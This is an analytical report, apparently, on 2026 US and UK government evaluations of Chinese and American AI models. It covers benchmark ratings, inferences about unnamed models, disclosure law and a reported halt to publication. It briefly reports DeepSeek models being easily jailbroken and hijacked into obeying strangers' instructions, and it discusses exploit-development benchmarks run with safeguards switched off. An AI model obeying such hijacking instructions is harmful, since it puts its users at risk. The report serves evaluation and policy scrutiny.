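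Another complaint is about CAISI's cost comparison, which excluded American models that performed significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. That left only GPT-5.4 mini, and Takoekino presented this as reducing the whole American frontier to a single model. The criticism is fair if the question is how DeepSeek's prices compare with American prices in general. But CAISI used the filter only for the cost comparison, so it didn't affect the eight-month estimate. V4 Pro was still cheaper on most tests, so the filter didn't produce a flattering result for the United States either.

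A more serious challenge comes from the index that the company Artificial Analysis uses to rank models. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasts CAISI's chart, on which the American lead appears to be growing, with that index, on which it has stayed roughly constant. CAISI wrote that American models tend to lead by roughly eight months, but it did not write that the lead was growing. The widening comes from the trend lines on its chart. The two measures also combine different tests, so a lead could grow in one and stay constant in the other.

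Later estimates of how far Chinese developers lag range from three months to a possible nine. UK AISI's July 2026 estimate of four to seven months applied only to cyber. *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in*, a report on that estimate by the Swedish business site Dagens PS, put Chinese developers four months behind in its headline and explained further down that the figure applied only in some cases. Khanna's letter to Lutnick mentioned three to six months. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) raised the possibility of a gap of up to nine months.

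Some of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. A 3% difference in performance can't be converted directly into months, because the number of months depends on how hard the tests are. V4 Pro was within three percentage points of the best American model in mathematics but, by CAISI's estimate, eight months behind overall. The date of the comparison also matters. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July 2026, but newer models had pushed it down to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

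Eight months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the lag for one model, V4 Pro, in spring 2026, on a set of tests that gave a lot of weight to cyber and unfamiliar tasks. The Chinese government would be unwise to treat that lag as fixed in its planning, because CAISI's result for GLM-5.2, about ten weeks after the V4 Pro report, implied a lag about two months shorter.

### Reports written partly to persuade

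When CAISI published its first DeepSeek report, Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". He called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted" and credited President Trump's AI Action Plan. Ticong (2025) repeated his warning alongside the test results in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so some readers saw the political claims and the measurements together. Lutnick used the Kimi K3 assessment in a similar way in July 2026, though UK AISI and CAISI had called their results preliminary.

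Eric Hartford, who develops open models himself, attacked the first report in an essay called *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, subtitled "How NIST Turned Open Science into a Security Scare". He stressed that the report contained no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or stolen data. This usefully corrects Lutnick's language, because a reader could easily take "dangerous" to mean that DeepSeek spies on its users. But it does not refute CAISI's findings on hijacking, because an agent that obeys a stranger's instructions puts its user at risk even if its developer intended no harm.

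The Decoder suspected CAISI of having a political agenda. There is no public evidence that anyone altered CAISI's scores. Political pressure can affect a report less obviously, through which models are tested, which findings go into the summary and which results stay unpublished. A foreign analyst can't see how those decisions were made and has to allow for political influence on them.

An official's wish to persuade makes his statements weaker evidence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a Chinese analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that the American lead is large, meaning more than six months. The analyst thinks the Commerce Secretary is 95% likely to announce a large lead if there is one and 85% likely if there isn't, because he wants people to buy American models either way. By Bayes' rule, the announcement raises the analyst's estimate only to about 53% (0.95 / (0.95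 + 0.85)). A test result that is 80% likely if the lead is large and 20% likely if it isn't would raise the estimate from 50% to 80%.

The analyst should therefore give more weight to findings that the Commerce Department would rather not have published. In September 2025, CAISI reported that an American model was cheaper than DeepSeek's best, which suited Lutnick's message. In May 2026, it reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven tests. The second finding is more convincing because CAISI's political superiors had no reason to want it.

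## What do comparison models, averages and unnamed models reveal or hide?

A government report on one company's model usually includes results for other companies' models. CAISI's May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro named three American models and gave their scores in full. Twelve weeks later, the joint UK AISI and CAISI report on Kimi K3 gave only an average for unnamed American models. Naming the models reveals more to rivals, but the average hides less than it seems to, especially from the companies whose models it includes.

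### Results on companies not under review

CAISI's evaluation was of DeepSeek V4 Pro, but its table also compares OpenAI with Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all nine tests.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 71% | 46% | 25 |
| PortBench (software, private) | 78% | 60% | 18 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (reasoning, semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 16 |
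| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 8 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 72% | 7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 5 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 2 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 1 |

Both companies could have found out most of this themselves, because both models were on sale and most of the tests are public. PortBench is the main exception. The 18-point gap on it suggests that the models differ more in programming ability than either company might have thought from the public software test, where they were only two points apart. The PortBench gap is probably not due to chance, because CAISI later gave V4 Pro's score on that test a margin of error of 5.4 points, and if the American scores have similar margins, the gap between them has a margin of about 8.

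Each company also learned how its model had done on PortBench, a test it cannot run. Anthropic could conclude that Opus 4.6 was worse at rewriting programs in another language than its public scores suggested. But it could not tell how the model had failed, because CAISI scores PortBench on a continuous scale instead of pass or fail. A score of 60% could mean that Opus 4.6 completed six tasks in ten, or that it got a bit more than halfway through each one.

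The comparison was also slightly out of date when CAISI published it. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, two months before GPT-5.5, and UK AISI had tested Opus 4.6's successor, Opus 4.7, by the end of April. Opus 4.7 scored 48.6% on a set of cyber tasks and GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, according to The Decoder. OpenAI therefore already had good evidence that it was ahead of Anthropic's public models in cyber, but it could not tell from CAISI's report how Opus 4.7 would do on PortBench. CAISI also left out Mythos Preview, which was not on public sale.

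CAISI did not say whether it turned off the American models' safeguards for the hacking test. If Opus 4.6 refused some challenges or a filter stopped it, the 46% figure underestimates its skill. An underestimate would matter more to Anthropic than to DeepSeek, because customers choosing between American models might also read the table.

Companies also publish each other's scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 lists GPT-5.5 as a reference model that scored less than half as much as Mythos 5 on a test of writing software exploits. It also includes a statement from UK AISI that Mythos 5 did better than GPT-5.5 on expert-level cyber tasks. So it is not unusual for a government report to name a company's model as a reference. Such a report gives rivals new information mainly when the test is private or the government used a version of the model that rivals cannot get.

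The age of the reference models matters too. In its July 2026 comparison of open and closed models, UK AISI named Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were then five to ten months old. It also published what some of them cost to run. On tasks that Opus 4.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Any customer could have measured these costs, and Anthropic was already selling better models, so naming Opus 4.6 did Anthropic little competitive harm.

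### How much does a relative score conceal?

An institute can also describe a model's performance only relative to other models. In its statement on Mythos 5, UK AISI said the model performed "comparably to Mythos Preview" on expert-level tasks but gave no score. Readers learn how the models compare but not how many tasks any of them solved.

Comparing a model with a reference model hides its absolute ability only from readers who have no other information about the reference model. UK AISI had already published GPT-5.5's score of 71.4% on expert-level tasks, so when it said Mythos 5 was ahead of GPT-5.5, readers could infer that Mythos 5 would score above 71.4%, as long as the tasks and settings had not changed much.

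A relative result can be more useful than a percentage if the reader can try the reference model. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as good as Opus 4.6 on its narrow cyber tasks. A bank that wants to know what an attacker could do with GLM-5.2 can buy access to Opus 4.6 and have it attack a copy of the bank's network, although Anthropic's safeguards may block this. The bank could not have learned what to expect from a score of, say, 60% on private tasks. When the reference model is Mythos Preview, only Anthropic and its chosen partners can make this comparison.

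### From many scores to one number

CAISI also combines results from many tests into a single estimate of each model's ability. It uses a method inspired by item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams. IRT can compare students who sit different exams if the exams share some questions, because the right and wrong answers show how good each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats the models as students and the tasks as questions.

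In the version CAISI chose, each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability. The chance rises towards 100% for easier tasks and falls towards zero for harder ones. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the observed results. For the chart in the V4 Pro report, CAISI fitted 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It weighted the five fields equally, and the benchmarks within each field equally.

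The formula is easier to use with odds, meaning the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. A model with a 50% chance of success has odds of 1, and one with an 80% chance has odds of 4. The odds equal e raised to the power θᵢ − δⱼ. When we divide one model's odds by another's on the same task, the difficulty δⱼ cancels out, so one model's odds are the same multiple of the other's on every task.

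CAISI converts the abilities to a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, on which 400 points multiply the odds by ten. (In the V4 Pro report it described the same scale as a threefold increase for every 200 points, which is a rounded version of √10 ≈ 3.16.) It gave GPT-5.5 a rating of 1260 and V4 Pro a rating of 800. The difference is 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds are

10^(460/400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14 times as high.

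If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 and GPT-5.5's are about 14. GPT-5.5 should then solve the task 14/15 of the time, or about 93%. The effect on the success rate depends on how hard the task is for V4 Pro:

| V4 Pro solves the task | GPT-5.5 should solve it |
|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 61% |
| 25% | 82% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 75% | 98% |
| 90% | 99% |

CAISI gave both ratings a 95% margin of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the difference has a margin of about 40 points, and GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are between 11 and 18 times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed between 92% and 95% of the time.

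A reader could easily misuse the figure of 14 by applying it to average scores, when it describes the odds of solving an individual task. On the ARC reasoning test, GPT-5.5 scored 79% and V4 Pro 46%, which makes GPT-5.5's odds only about 4.4 times as high. The rating can still be right, because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose V4 Pro solves half of a test's tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, for an average of 50%. From the table, GPT-5.5 would solve them 99% and 61% of the time, for an average of 80%. Its odds based on the average scores are then only about 4 times V4 Pro's, although they are 14 times as high on every task.

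The formula fits other tests less well. GPT-5.5's odds were 1.5 times V4 Pro's on SWE-Bench Verified, 1.3 times on FrontierScience, and the same on PUMaC 2024. Such small differences are hard to explain by mixing tasks alone. More likely, V4 Pro is closer to GPT-5.5 in some kinds of work than in others, which a formula that gives each model a single overall ability cannot represent.

### What a rival loses and gains from a single rating

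V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, and was one point behind on GPQA-Diamond. Yet Opus 4.6 has a rating of 999, about 200 points higher, which should mean that its odds of success are about three times as high on every task. Its rating is higher because it did better at cyber, abstract reasoning and software. If CAISI had published only the ratings, DeepSeek would not have known that its model already beat a leading American model at mathematics, nor would Anthropic have known where DeepSeek was catching up.

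The rating can also hide missing results. GPT-5.4 mini has no score on the ARC test because CAISI had technical problems with the run, and CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on the hacking test from a sample. IRT can handle such gaps, but a reader who sees only 749 for GPT-5.4 mini and 800 for V4 Pro would not know about the gaps. The 51-point difference is also slightly smaller than its margin of error of about 54, so the ratings do not establish that V4 Pro is better.

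The rating reveals more about rank and rate of progress. GPT-5.5 is 261 points above Opus 4.6, far more than the margins of error, and a reader can see this without knowing anything about the nine tests. The rating can also help a rival estimate how fast a company is improving. CAISI put V4 Pro about level with GPT-5, so GPT-5 should be rated about 800. If so, OpenAI gained roughly 460 points in the eight or so months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and its models' odds of solving a given task grew tenfold about every seven months.

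That is a rough estimate of OpenAI's rate of progress, taken from a report on DeepSeek. A competitor planning its next model would want this estimate, because it has to aim for the level OpenAI will have reached when that model is ready. However, it could get a similar estimate from public benchmarks, and OpenAI may not keep progressing at the same speed.

### The unnamed American models in the Kimi K3 report

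In July 2026 the two institutes compared Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with what they called "the most recent frontier cyber-capable models". They named GLM-5.2 but, without giving a reason, left the American models unnamed and averaged their results.

| Measure | Unnamed US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| ExploitBench tasks solved at the highest level | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | None |
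| Average progress in The Last Ones (32 steps) | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported the exact percentages from the institutes' chart. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026), in the South China Morning Post, gave the same scores and noted that the American models were unnamed.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) is a public test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It uses 41 flaws from V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Google had already fixed all of them, and the model sees the fix. The test checks for 16 separate achievements rather than a single pass or fail. The first is to make the browser run the faulty code. Later ones include causing a crash, reading and changing memory inside V8's protected area, and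 doing the same outside it. At the highest level, the attacker can run any code they like. Epoch AI explains that the percentage is the average share of these achievements a model reaches, so 76.2% is about 12 of 16 and 32.2% is about 5.

### Who was in the average?

A rival can try to identify the unnamed models by comparing the averages with results that the developers, UK AISI and the ExploitBench researchers have published under the models' own names:

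| Model | ExploitBench score | Highest level reached | Complete runs of The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 78% | More than half of 41 | 6 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 69% | 18 of 41 | 3 of 10, later 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 34% | 0 of 41 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |

GPT-5.5, which scored 34%, was almost certainly not in the average. If the average covered two models, the other would have needed to score 118%. If it covered three, the other two would have needed to average 97%, far above any published score. The same reasoning rules out Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which scored 40%.

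Mythos 5 fits much better, although Anthropic sells it only to a small group of trusted partners. Anthropic released the same model to the public in June 2026 as Fable 5, with added filters that block work in areas such as cyber and biology. The institutes wrote that they had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the "publicly available versions of these models". Mythos 5 is essentially Fable 5 with its cyber filters off, so it would fit that description. The description also counts against Mythos Preview, which had no publicly available version.

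The best candidate for a second model is GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes it as "competitive with Mythos Preview" on ExploitBench while using about a third as many output tokens, but does not give the score in the text. If Mythos 5 scored 78% and the average of two models was 76.2%, the other scored 74.4%, which is plausible for a model that OpenAI compared with Mythos Preview. UK AISI certainly had access to GPT-5.6, because OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has sections on UK AISI's tests of the models' alignment and safeguards.

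The results on The Last Ones, a simulated attack, also suggest which two models did best. UK AISI and CAISI wrote that four publicly released closed-weight models had completed it, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The score of 6 matches Mythos 5's, while the score of 7 matches no named result in the table and so could be GPT-5.6 Sol's.

The average is therefore most likely that of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both without their system-level safeguards. A rival could reasonably guess this but could not be sure.

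### Why the match stays uncertain

The names "Mythos 5" and "Mythos Preview" each cover more than one version of a model. A developer may give an institute an early checkpoint, as Anthropic did for UK AISI's test of Mythos 5 on The Last Ones. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed twice as many runs as the first. UK AISI warns in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates of what the best models can do. Epoch AI found that some of the public disagreement about Mythos Preview arose because people were discussing different versions of it.

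Reported results can change from one publication to the next even without a new version of the model. UK AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, and two weeks later it reported 3 of 10. A rival that tries to match a score of 6 with a score of 7 is relying on a difference no bigger than this.

ExploitBench scores also depend on how the tester runs the model. Lee and Brumley tried a version in which the software encourages the model during the task, for example by asking it to continue if it stops early. With encouragement, GPT-5.5 built basic attack tools from 22 of the flaws instead of 13, but the figure for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8. Mythos Preview reached the highest level on 18 flaws without encouragement and 16 with it. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) combined the two sets of attempts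 and reported 21. All three figures are correct, and the institutes' figure of 20 is within their range.

The institutes may also have calculated their percentage differently from Anthropic, which published two figures for Mythos 5. The model averaged 10.75 of 16 achievements per attempt, or 67%, but it achieved 78% of what was possible over three attempts taken together. If the institutes' 76.2% is an average per attempt, it is higher than any of the scores above and doesn't match Mythos 5.

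Chance adds further uncertainty because the test included only 41 flaws. Reaching the highest level on 18 of them is compatible with an underlying success rate from about 30% to 59%, by the method used earlier for the 2024 reports. The test therefore cannot reliably separate a model that scored 18 from one that scored 20 or 22.

A rival can learn the most important fact without solving this puzzle. At least one American model scored 76.2% or more, because the highest score in a group cannot be below the average. If there were only two models, neither scored below 52.4%, since the other could not have scored above 100%.

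### What the average told whom

Moonshot would have learned little from the names. Anthropic had published Mythos 5's 78% score six weeks earlier, so Moonshot already knew roughly how far ahead the best American model was. It could not have measured this itself, because Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts at ExploitBench, after an average of 27 turns. The institutes added official confirmation and results for The Last Ones, which no outsider can run.

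An average does much less to hide results from the companies included in it. If the institutes averaged two companies' models, a company that knows its own result can work out the other's. A company that scored 78% would double the 76.2% average and subtract 78, which leaves 74.4% for its competitor. It could do the same with the 20 flaws and the 28.5 steps. This is a realistic possibility because developers that cooperate with the institutes usually see the findings on their own models. With five models in the average, the company would learn only the average of the other four.

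Statistical offices have long had this problem with industries that contain only two firms, and they usually solve it by not publishing an average for so small a group. That rule would be hard to follow here because few companies had a model that could reach the highest level of ExploitBench in July 2026, and adding weaker models to enlarge the group would have lowered the average and changed its meaning.

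The choice of models for the average also affected how Kimi K3 looked. The institutes compared it with the best American models and found a gap of 44 points. They could also have compared it with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released about three months before Kimi K3. GPT-5.5 scored 28% on one of Anthropic's two measures and 34% on the other, and Kimi K3's 32.2% lies between them. Neither model reached the highest level in the standard test. The comparison is imperfect because Lee and Brumley used GPT-5.5 through its public service, where safeguards may have lowered its scores. But it suggests that Kimi K3 was roughly three months behind the best model OpenAI then sold to the public, and much further behind the top two or so models.

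Both descriptions are accurate, but newspaper readers saw only the one with the 44-point gap. Shen presented the result as a challenge to Washington's growing anxiety about Chinese open models. Readers who also knew GPT-5.5's score might have found the result less reassuring.

The missing comparison also matters for what people inferred about Moonshot. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distillation, meaning training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggested that the cyber results support this. Anthropic's filters block advanced cyber requests, so a model trained on Fable's answers would have learned little about attacks, which could explain why Kimi K3 was better at general tests than at cyber. This is possible, but the evidence is weak. GPT-5.5 had about the same ExploitBench score, which can be explained without distillation,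 and Kimi K3 did better at cyber than GLM-5.2, the previous leader among open models.

### Trend lines and coded names

UK AISI has used two other ways to publish results without linking them to a company. One is to publish trend lines, as in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025, which draws on two years of tests.

A trend hides the results of individual models much better than a small average does. When UK AISI recalculated its 4.7-month doubling time for cyber tasks, leaving out one model at a time, the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. A rival therefore can't work out one model's result from the published figure, because removing any one model barely changes it.

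This protection fails when one model is far better than the rest. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above the trend in spring 2026, and UK AISI named both when it reported this. It could hardly have kept them anonymous, because Anthropic had already said publicly that Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at cyber, and readers would have guessed which model an unnamed point above the line represented. A trend is also of limited use to a company that wants to know about a particular competitor, or to a buyer choosing between two products.

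In its first technical post, in May 2024, UK AISI gave results for several leading models under code names. A code name hides the developer but keeps each model's results together. Readers can see, for example, that the model that did best in chemistry was poor at hacking, which an average would hide. But a rival can use this pattern of results to identify the models.

Suppose an institute publishes results for five models that are on sale, using codes instead of their names. There are 120 ways to match the names to the codes. A rival runs the models on one of the same tests, or a similar one, and ranks them by score. If the scores are far enough apart, this one ranking identifies all five, and the rival can then look up their results on the institute's private tests too. If two models score nearly the same, the rival needs a second test on which they differ.

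The rival cannot do this for an unreleased model, so coded names work best where secrecy matters most to the developer. They also work better if the institute publishes fewer results per model, but readers then lose the detail that makes coded results more useful than an average.

### What can a sceptical reader check?

Readers can check most of the V4 Pro report because CAISI named its reference models and published the reasoning setting for each one, the agent software and the token budgets. A university that doubts GPT-5.5's 81% on SWE-Bench Verified can run the same model on the same tasks. Its score might differ somewhat because of the set-up, but a difference of 20 points would be good evidence of a mistake. The university can't check the PortBench scores, however.

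The ratings are harder to verify. Anyone can confirm that a 460-point gap means odds about 14 times as high, but calculating the ratings of 1260 and 800 requires knowing which of the 35 models solved which tasks, and the table gives only nine percentages. In May 2026 CAISI wrote that it planned to publish a more detailed account of the method. Releasing the task-by-task results for the public benchmarks would help more and would reveal little to rivals, who can run these benchmarks themselves.

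Readers of the Kimi K3 report can check the Chinese side of the comparison but not the American side. Lee and Brumley have published the code for ExploitBench and the full transcripts of the public models' attempts. Anyone who downloads Kimi K3's weights can try to reproduce its 32.2%. This need not be expensive, since Lee and Brumley spent about $670 on three attempts at each of the 41 flaws with Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, or about $5.41 per attempt.

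Nobody outside the two governments and the developers can do the same for the 76.2%. Readers do not know which models to run, how many there were, or exactly how the institutes calculated the score. Even guessing the models correctly would not help much, because customers cannot switch off the safeguards on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A trusted partner with access to Mythos 5 could test it, but a full set of 123 attempts would cost roughly $25,000 if each attempt cost about $204, the average for Mythos Preview.

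Naming a model does not make a result independent, though. ExploitBench, by Lee and Brumley, names Mythos Preview, but Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, say the company ran all the Claude models itself. It gave the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them but published transcripts only for the public models. Outside readers have to trust Anthropic's runs and Lee and Brumley's check of them, much as readers of the Kimi K3 report have to trust the two institutes.

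Some details that sceptical readers want would also help the companies whose models were averaged to identify each other's results. If the institutes had said that they averaged two models, readers could have judged the figure better, but each developer could have been certain that it could work out the other's score by subtraction. The institutes could have avoided this risk and still explained how they calculated the percentage. They could also name the models a few months later, when the developers would probably have replaced them.

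## Who decides what is withheld, and why was US publication reportedly halted in June 2026?

No law obliges CAISI or UK AISI to publish what it learns about a model. Officials decide what to publish, and developers can influence those decisions because they control access to closed models. In June 2026, White House officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. This account comes from unnamed sources, who describe national-security concerns and a contest between agencies. No official seems to have said publicly that rivals were learning too much from the reports.

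### What the rules require

NIST's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release, but did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 therefore went beyond what the agreements required.

Public descriptions of the agreements mention no right for a developer to edit or veto a report. But both companies saw initial findings before release in 2024, so they could point out errors or object to details. A developer that disliked a draft could also refuse to supply its next model, which may give it more influence than a formal right of review would.

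Two US laws protect what a company tells the government in confidence. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets or other confidential business information without legal authority. The penalties are a fine, up to a year in prison and loss of their job.

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records, but its Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from outside the government. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

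These laws would clearly protect a closed model's weights or training methods if a developer handed them over. Test scores are a harder case, because the institute produces them itself. A developer could argue that a score reveals something about a confidential product. That argument is fairly strong before the model is released and weak afterwards, when any customer can run similar tests.

The closest thing to a public right of review comes from a 1987 executive order that requires agencies to notify a company before releasing its confidential commercial information under FOIA, so that the company can object. The order applies to requests for records, so it gives a developer no say over a report that CAISI chooses to write.

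British law is broadly similar. UK AISI is part of a government department, so the Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to it. The Act exempts trade secrets and information whose release would harm commercial interests, but officials must weigh that harm against the public interest in disclosure. The American exemption has no such test. Separate British exemptions cover information the government received in confidence and information it must withhold for national security.

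None of these laws stops an institute from publishing its own measurements of a model that is already on sale. An institute that withholds such results has usually chosen to do so or been told to by a higher authority.

### Five reports from more than forty evaluations

CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. By then it had published about five reports on named models, counting the two it wrote with UK AISI in 2024. If each report corresponds to one evaluation, the public has seen about one in eight. The true share could differ, because CAISI has not explained what it counts as an evaluation.

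The published reports are not a representative sample. The two on American developers' models date from 2024, and the three that followed were about Chinese models, with American models included only for comparison.

This selective publication could mislead a buyer. CAISI described in detail how easily DeepSeek's models could be jailbroken and hijacked, but it has published no equivalent study of a current American model. American models also have weaknesses, and UK AISI has found some in OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The two companies' documents list none found by CAISI, as Transformer observed, but CAISI may have reported some privately.

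The selection also affects what a rival can infer when a model has no published report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an institute tests 100 models and gets alarming results for 10. It publishes none of the alarming results and 81 of the 90 ordinary ones. Of the 19 models without a published report, 10 had alarming results, so a rival can put the chance of an alarming result for any one of them at 53%.

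Now suppose the institute publishes only 5 of the 90 ordinary results. It is silent about 95 models, and each has about an 11% chance of being alarming, hardly more than the 10% the rival would have assumed without any reports. An institute that publishes almost nothing therefore keeps its alarming findings secret much better than one that withholds only those, but the public also loses 76 harmless results.

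CAISI's treatment of American models is close to the second case, so a foreign government cannot conclude much from the absence of a CAISI report on a model such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. They must also design a voluntary framework, under which:

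1. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose cyber capabilities exceed a threshold. The NSA's director makes that decision.
2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
3. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners that get early access, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

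The order expressly rules out requiring a licence or permit to release a model. It also provides for intellectual property protection and appropriate nondisclosure terms for developers, so anything learned during the 30 days is secret by default.

CAISI does not appear in the order. The leading agencies must consult the Commerce Secretary, through the director of NIST, but the order gives Commerce no decision of its own. It also contains no instruction to stop publishing model assessments. The classified process covers only cyber capabilities, so the order gives no obvious reason to withhold scores in mathematics or software engineering.

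Under the order, agencies share assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", with no provision for telling the public. In a letter later that month, a senator wrote that the NSA's director decides when to share them. But the order has the director decide which models are covered and makes the agencies jointly responsible for sharing the assessments.

### The instruction to stop publishing

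The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported on 9 June that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. Hindustan Times republished the article. CAISI continued to evaluate models internally.

The Journal's sources described a struggle over who controls testing. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed for security to play a bigger part in evaluation, and some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say. Others were upset with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. OpenAI had talked with officials about the importance of preserving CAISI's power.

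White House spokeswoman Liz Huston replied that the entire administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. The Journal did not quote anyone denying the instruction.

CAISI had already lost some of its independence that spring. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In May White House officials told CAISI to take down the announcement of its agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI, according to the Journal's sources.

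The White House may not have simply seized control of CAISI from the Commerce Department. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* summarises a 12 October article by the news site The Information. It cites a senior Commerce official who said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had himself invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to co-manage the unit six months earlier. If so, Cairncross was already helping to run CAISI about two months before the halt.

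The same article described a plan to have three senior CAISI officials report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with Commerce had shown the need to bring CAISI's leadership closer to White House decisions on AI. That explanation fits the account of a contest between agencies and doesn't mention rival companies or states.

### Senator Budd's letter

On 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios asking them to let CAISI continue its work alongside the security agencies and publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

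Budd argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He accepted that the NSA's expertise was critical and that adversaries might steal American technology, so his disagreement with the White House was fairly narrow. He wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together, and did not rule out officials withholding some results.

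### The halt was not total

CAISI published two assessments of Chinese models in July, and has continued to publish guidance on methods:

| Date in 2026 | Publication | Results for named models |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | Yes, including some American models for comparison |
| 23 July | Preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, with UK AISI | Yes, but the American models are unnamed |
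| 16 October | Practices for handling incidents in AI training and testing, with the NSA and CISA | No |
| 24 November | Draft on measuring uplift, meaning how much a model helps people do a task | No |

Six weeks after the Journal's report, UK AISI and CAISI issued an assessment that found the Chinese model Kimi K3 well behind the best American models in cyber capabilities. Perhaps the instruction never covered Chinese models, or officials made exceptions for them. Exceptions would make sense, because CAISI's duties under Trump's AI Action Plan include publishing evaluations of leading Chinese models. The halt may also have been relaxed for a few weeks.

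In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that CAISI "has stopped publishing its research", but that does not describe all of CAISI's work. The October guidance contains ten practices for organisations that train or test AI agents, such as restricting an agent's network access and preparing ways to shut it down quickly, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. NIST asked for public comments on the uplift draft two weeks after the Associated Press article.

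The article is more accurate about assessments of particular models, since Kimi K3 appears to be the last one that CAISI assessed publicly. The Journal had reported that the halt would last while the government implemented the order. The order set a deadline of 1 August for the classified process and the framework, so by November the original reason for the halt had apparently lapsed.

### A testing framework nobody outside can read

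The White House completed the voluntary framework by the beginning of August. On 5 August, Semafor reported that the White House had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to publish the details.

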